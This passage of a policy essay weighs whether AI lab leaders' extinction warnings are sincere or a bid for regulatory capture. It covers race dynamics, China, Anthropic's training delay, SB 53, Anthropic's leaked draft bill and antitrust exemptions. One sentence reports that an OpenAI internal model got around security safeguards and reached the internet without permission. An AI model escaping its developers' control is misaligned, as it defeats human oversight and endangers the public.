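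Amodei writes that a Race to the Top works better from the front, but he concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". The industry's history suggests that this acceleration is large. In 2015 Altman told Elon Musk in an email that people almost certainly couldn't stop AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google built it first. The two men helped start OpenAI that year. Amodei and several colleagues later left OpenAI, partly over safety, and founded Anthropic. People who thought they could be more careful than the leader at the time started both companies, which then became its competitors.

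Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who takes the extinction risk seriously, argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic's racing pushes others to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety practices. He doesn't think this tradeoff is a good one, because he considers even Anthropic's practices badly inadequate. He also notes that Amodei grants that a company can set an example from second place, though with less force. If so, Anthropic has a better option than leading or leaving the race, which is to stay slightly behind, keep much of its influence, and do less to speed up the others.

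The calculation also treats the other companies' behavior as fixed. If all of them could stop together and bring the risk down to 3%, say, that would be better than every figure in the list. A leader who relies on "rivals would build anyway" should therefore be trying hard to make it untrue. Calling for a slowdown is one way to try, but Amodei could hardly claim to have done that before 2026. He says a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but he still calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable".

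He adds that if he came to believe nobody could build AI safely, "we would stop". This is consistent with the claim that others would carry on regardless, because if care made no difference, Anthropic's presence could only speed up development. But Amodei doesn't say what evidence would persuade him, and he has a large financial stake in not being persuaded.

### China

Amodei's other worry is that a dictatorship will build advanced AI first. In the September essay he wrote that not building AI deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". In November he wrote that American companies' models were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

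Competition with China gives the United States some reason to keep building, but it is a much weaker reason for *Anthropic* to do so. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, OpenAI and Google would still be ahead of the Chinese companies, and Anthropic's staff would probably go to work for those two American labs. To justify Anthropic's work, Amodei needs his claim about a careful lab, and competition with China strengthens that case only if America would lose its lead without Anthropic.

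Amodei also thinks the United States can hold China back without racing. In January 2026 he wrote that China was several years behind in making advanced chips in quantity, and that there was "no reason to give a giant boost" to its AI industry (SiliconANGLE, 2026). He wants to keep export controls on chips while seeking a safety agreement with China. The better those controls work, the more time American companies have to slow down, so his position on export controls supports the slowdown he is asking for.

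The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, draws a stronger conclusion from the same lead. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, writes that making the risk very small would probably take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. The group would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate an international deal. The group would resume research only if China insisted on racing, and would then go as slowly as it could without losing.

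### What the companies have done

Andreessen's advice to watch what the leaders do is sound if people look for actions that an insincere leader would have been less likely to take. A call for everyone to slow down is weak evidence of sincerity, since a general slowdown might suit a company that is already ahead. The media scholar Dave Karpf observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (Albergotti 2026) suggests another commercial motive for such a call, which is that spending billions on a race to build the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch.

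Slowing down unilaterally is better evidence, because it could hurt the company. Amodei announced in November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, until January, to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the files that contain the trained model. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and was moving more than 100 technical staff, including several of its most senior capabilities leads, to safety and security work. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make later models more capable.

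Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's group modeled the training delay and found that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. The figure is so small partly because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. The 14-day wait could matter more. If companies kept to it throughout the period when AI is rapidly improving AI, the group expects it to postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks.

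The small figure is a good reason not to feel much safer. It is weaker evidence about Amodei's sincerity, which is better judged by what the company gives up by delaying. Outsiders can't easily see how much that is. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have reached a natural gap between training runs and called it a pause. It might have, although employees would know, and so might the outside evaluators whom Anthropic has begun to admit. Some of the measures also make commercial sense, since better security keeps competitors from stealing its models. Moving senior researchers off capabilities work is harder to explain that way. If Amodei decides in January that the safety work isn't good enough and extends the delay, as he has promised, that will be stronger evidence of his sincerity than the first six weeks.

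OpenAI's conduct is less revealing. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, but only after an internal model had got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. A company that dismissed the extinction warnings might still stop to fix that security failure. Constantin notes that Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for the latest leap in its Gemini models the day before Amodei's announcement. That supports Amodei's claim that his rivals won't wait for him.

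Evidence also comes from employees below the leaders. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported in September 2026 that the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Coxon's willingness to give up a job is good evidence that Coxon believes the warning, but only indirect evidence about those who stayed. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, evidently describing the same case in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (2026), says the departing researcher claimed that people building AI privately believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. This is secondhand, but someone who has just quit in protest has little reason to flatter former colleagues. If the claim is true, it makes the leaders look more honest but their decision to keep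 building harder to defend.

The same newsletter reported that Anthropic's Evan Hubinger personally put the risk of extinction above 10% within a decade. Giving an estimate is a smaller sacrifice than resigning, and Hubinger's job is to work on the problem, so his estimate is weak evidence of what Amodei believes. But it makes it harder to claim that nobody inside the companies takes extinction seriously.

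Goertzel considers the thesis that superhuman AI would kill everyone "extremely incorrect". He sees Amodei's call for a slowdown as self-deception, somewhere between honesty and lying. Outsiders can't rule this out. Anthropic's justification for building AI depends on guesses about how careful the company is and how much it speeds up the race, and even a sincere person who profits from one answer may lean toward it without noticing.

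### Critics who believe the warnings

Bengio uses the dilemma too, as accelerationists do. Andreessen infers from the leaders' decision to build that they don't mean what they say. In his October 2026 post, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio agrees with the leaders that the danger is real and objects to the building.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has warned about AI for two decades, go further. In *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), they argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, the expected outcome is human extinction. If they are right, the defense of the careful lab fails. If the invented figures were 95% with the careful lab and 96% without it, the lab's care would lower the risk by one point, while anything that delayed superintelligence would give governments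 more time to stop it altogether, as the researchers want them to. The defense therefore works only if the danger is large enough to worry about but small enough for a careful company to reduce, which is roughly what Amodei estimates.

Karpf grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine and agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But he doubts that Amodei should set the pace, or that the industry should regulate itself at all, and this objection doesn't depend on how large the danger is. He wants people to take Amodei's writing "just seriously enough to stop entrusting him with so much power". An honest executive can still misjudge how careful his company is, and at present whether it keeps building depends largely on his own estimate.

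## Would the rules the labs ask for protect them from competitors?

A perfectly sincere executive can still ask for a rule that ruins his rivals, so the rules need a test of their own. Yandle supplied one in 1999. Bootleggers, he wrote, usually endorse the details of a regulation, and he listed the details that should make people suspicious:

- a mandated technology, such as the scrubbers;
- stricter requirements for new plants than for old ones;
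- grandfather clauses, which exempt whoever was there first;
- special review procedures for new entrants.

Sometimes a simple limit on output is enough to benefit a firm, as it was for Weyerhaeuser. Yandle thought bootleggers were unlikely to support performance standards, which set a required result and let each firm find the cheapest way to reach it.

These signs mostly show whether a rule raises rivals' costs, which is what Andreessen has in mind when he talks about a cartel. But an AI lab could also gain from a weak federal rule that displaces stronger state ones, even if no competitor suffers. It could also gain from legal permission to coordinate a slowdown with its competitors, so that they all spend less on the race.

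### Altman's licenses

On May 16, 2023, two weeks before the extinction statement, Altman asked a Senate subcommittee for a new agency that would license AI work above a certain scale and could revoke those licenses. He never produced a bill, so only the outline of his proposal can be assessed.

A license requirement is the purest form of special review for new entrants. Elon Musk founded xAI that same year, and under Altman's plan it might well have needed permission to build its first large model. OpenAI had been selling GPT-4 since March. According to Fortune (2026), Sacks later called this kind of agency "a DMV for AI" and predicted long queues of models waiting for approval. Such queues would hurt a startup more than a company that already has a product to sell while it waits.

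Altman told the senators that the rules should spare small companies and open-source projects. That would exempt hobbyists and most startups, but not a rich newcomer trying to catch OpenAI, the competitor OpenAI had most reason to fear. The safety standards he described were better on this count, since they concerned what a model could do, such as copying itself, not how to build one.

The licenses Altman proposed fit Andreessen's charge quite well, because they could have raised costs for rivals, but OpenAI's later actions don't. In June 2023 Time reported that the company had lobbied the European Union to weaken parts of its AI Act, and in May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous. If he had thought licensing would lock in OpenAI's lead, he probably wouldn't have given it up so easily.

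### California's SB 53

SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic). If a developer of such a model has more than $500 million in annual revenue, it must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarize its risk assessments when it releases a model. Developers with less revenue have fewer duties, mainly to publish basic information about their models and report serious incidents. A startup below the compute threshold has none of these duties.

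The law includes none of the items on Yandle's list. Each company writes its own safety plan, no company needs a license, and newcomers face lighter requirements than established firms. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it praised the exemptions for startups and said the requirements would formalize practices that it and other leading labs already followed.

Yandle would have been wary of that last remark, because a firm that already uses a technology is glad when it becomes compulsory. But a safety plan costs little compared with the models it covers. An H100, a common AI chip, does roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so 10²⁶ operations take about 70 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that costs $140 million, and a developer with that much to spend can afford to hire someone to write the plan.

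If the companies gained anything from SB 53, it was probably a law that requires little of them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills up to June 2026, finds that the most pro-regulatory bills made little progress, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. Newsom vetoed a tougher predecessor, SB 1047, in 2024 after OpenAI and many investors opposed it, though a governor worried about jobs might have vetoed it without their lobbying.

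### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the 37-page draft does not name Anthropic. But a company spokesperson confirmed the draft and said it represented proposals Anthropic had been advocating since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

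The draft would put the Commerce Department in charge of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Outside evaluators would examine the most powerful models every 180 days. Labs could pay these evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to report it.

To block a model, the department would have to show a federal court in Washington that there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The court could then suspend the model for an initial 45 days. States could no longer make their own rules on safety disclosure, incident reporting and evaluation, though they could still regulate matters such as privacy and child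 protection.

Sacks objected that the draft would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). He has a point about the compute threshold, which is a tenth of California's. At the prices above, 10²⁵ operations cost about $14 million, which many startups have. Sacks later said the threshold was about a hundredth of what the leading models use and would favor better-funded labs (EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*). The draft also counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning, so a startup that only adapted somebody else's large model might exceed the threshold, depending on how a court read that provision.

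How much this would hurt startups depends on the draft's other threshold, $500 million in revenue. If complying cost $5 million a year, that would be 5% of revenue for a company earning $100 million and 0.01% for one earning $50 billion, so without an exemption the rule would be a real barrier to entry. In Rijo's summary, the biggest labs would publish the safety plans and pay the evaluators. If Congress kept it that way, most of the startups Sacks worries about would avoid most of the cost.

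People who worry about extinction had the opposite complaint. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, explains that evaluators could certify themselves and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. A court deciding whether to block a model would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that no provision required the court to consider the harm of not blocking the model.

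Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make a dangerous model harder to block than it is under existing law. Yandle explained in 1999 why such an arrangement appeals to an industry. Under common law, he wrote, "somewhat unpredictable judges actually shut down polluters", whereas a federal statute gives an industry one uniform rule. The draft does leave state liability law in place, so survivors of a disaster could still sue.

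Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the company's draft bill in a post that Mowshowitz (2026) answers point by point in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino says federal law should override state law only narrowly, in return for a standard that is stronger overall. He also says that courts should apply a meaningful test because a government could abuse the power to halt a model, and that the thresholds came directly from California law.

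Mowshowitz replies that the draft was not a very strong federal standard, so this was a bad trade. He wants the government to take a dangerous model down first and argue about it later, because mistakes with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. He adds that the lab would have picked the evaluator, who would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the lab. It looks to him as though Anthropic is "choosing to prioritize their business interests".

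Cimino's worry about abuse is reasonable. Mowshowitz himself calls the way the government had already acted against Anthropic's Fable 5 model terrible and ad hoc. The defense of the thresholds is much weaker. SB 53 uses those numbers to define the risks a company must assess and disclose, while the draft uses them to decide when the government may stop a model, and also requires the danger to be imminent. Fifty deaths may be a sensible threshold for requiring disclosure, but it is a strange minimum for allowing the government to step in.

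Another possible excuse, that Anthropic was offering a compromise, seems weak. Cimino says some members of Congress hesitate to pass any AI law that doesn't also limit regulation. But Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had already introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, and Hashim judges Anthropic's draft much weaker than that bill, although better on security and on AI that automates AI research. If Anthropic had wanted the strongest bill it could get, it would probably not have proposed one weaker than a bill already in Congress.

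There is good evidence that the draft would have given Anthropic a weak federal rule in place of stronger state ones, and some evidence that it would have raised costs for smaller rivals. Sacks and the safety advocates can both be right, since a law can be a nuisance to a mid-sized company and still barely restrain a very large one. After the backlash, Anthropic promised revisions, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Cimino said these would make it clearer that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut a model down.

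### Slowing down together

Amodei's November plan is stricter than the draft. He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs and government power to block risky training. He also wants a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build its successor. Amodei says, in passages that Mowshowitz quotes with approval, that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", and that obeying it should not protect a company from lawsuits. If Anthropic's lobbyists ask for the same things, the company will have given up most of what it stood to gain from overriding state law.

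Axios reported that Sacks called this plan "regulatory capture". *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) says the plan generally met a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Government power to block training resembles Yandle's special review, and an official could use it against a newcomer. The waiting period is harder to explain as an attack on rivals, because it binds whoever has the strongest model. If Anthropic is three months ahead and is the only company that has to wait three months, it loses its lead.

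However, if every lab has to wait at the same stage, they all keep their positions, which suits the company in front. Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". In the same essay he said some forms of coordination between companies were legally challenging and would need government support.

Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, which would let them slow development together. An invented example shows why such an exemption is valuable. Suppose two labs each have $60 billion in annual revenue and spend $50 billion, largely to keep up with each other, leaving each with a $10 billion profit. If both cut their spending to $30 billion, neither loses customers to the other,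 and each lab's profit rises to $30 billion. Neither would dare to make that cut alone, because it could lose customers to the other.

Labs that feared extinction would want the same permission, so the request is no better evidence of motive than Amodei's call for a slowdown.

Cigarette companies made a similar request in 1969, when they offered to take their advertisements off television if Congress gave them an antitrust exemption to do so together. Congress instead banned the advertisements, starting in January 1971. The economist Woodrow Eckard later found that after the ban, competition between brands weakened and profit margins rose.

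People who aren't accelerationists also object to an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the exemption "a ruse", though they accept that the companies should hold safety talks, and they propose a way to structure them. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is a fool to say that AI needs no regulation, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. On the right, The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) told the companies to stop pretending they need antitrust law suspended so they can "form a cartel".

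Lawyers disagree about whether the labs need an antitrust exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether existing law can already distinguish genuine safety cooperation from a cartel. It probably can when labs share test methods or research on safeguards. An agreement to delay products is riskier, and in June Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) warned that antitrust law might prevent one. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineering association's rule that forbade members to compete on price. The engineers said that cheap bids led to unsafe buildings, but the Court refused to accept safety as an excuse for suppressing competition.

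Calling the legal worry a "ruse" goes too far, but a broad exemption is still a bad answer to it. Of all the labs' requests, the exemption most clearly offers them a gain from slowing down together. If Congress sets the pace by law, the companies need no exemption, since obeying a statute is not a conspiracy. The decision also stays with people who don't profit from the delay. Amodei's November plan mostly takes this approach.

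### Was Dodd-Frank a gift to the big banks?

Andreessen's example of Baptists losing to bootleggers is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Marshall Lux and Robert Greene of Harvard found in 2015 that community banks, which had been losing market share since the 1990s, lost it about twice as fast after the act as in the four years before. Hardly anyone founded a new bank after the act. This is roughly what Andreessen would predict.

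But Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich, economists at the Federal Reserve, estimated that at least three quarters of the fall in the number of new banks would have happened without any change in regulation, because low interest rates and a weak economy made banking unattractive. The act was also stricter for big banks, and many of its toughest rules originally applied only to those with at least $50 billion in assets. Christa Bouwman, Shuting Hu and Shane Johnson found that banks approaching the act's size thresholds slowed their growth, which they would be unlikely to do if the law favored larger banks.

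Compliance costs probably hurt small banks, but Andreessen is wrong to treat the act as the main reason the giants grew. Europe's 2018 privacy law, the GDPR, supports his argument better. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites cut their use of outside technology vendors by about 15% soon after the law took effect, and that the vendor market became about 17% more concentrated, with Google gaining relative to the rest. Big technology companies had lobbied hard to weaken that law. A rule can evidently protect companies that fought it, so a lab's support for a bill doesn't reliably show whether the bill will help it.

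### The other side's money

The same test applies to opponents of AI regulation. In 2025 Andreessen Horowitz backed a proposal in Congress to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, which Amodei publicly opposed. The Senate removed it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. The proposal would have spared AI companies state rules without imposing a federal standard, so by this measure the firm asked for a bigger favor than anything in Anthropic's draft. The firm invests in startups, which would save money under light rules, but it has also invested in OpenAI.

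Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the first backers of Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict AI laws. The group launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments and said it had raised $125 million by the end of that year. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's AI safety law. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. These figures date from early in the 2026 campaign.

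Brockman's spending fits poorly with Andreessen's theory. If the leading labs thought safety rules would protect them from competitors, OpenAI's president should have been paying to promote the rules, but he joined Andreessen's firm in paying to stop them. Anthropic's donation fits the theory better, although a company that believed its own warnings would also have made it.

Kevin Wei and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture. The experts mainly feared that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that put too much weight on some goals. They most often described companies influencing policy by setting the agenda. The interviews record what experts expect and can't show how a law affected competition. Measuring that will take time because SB 53 has been in force for less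 than a year.
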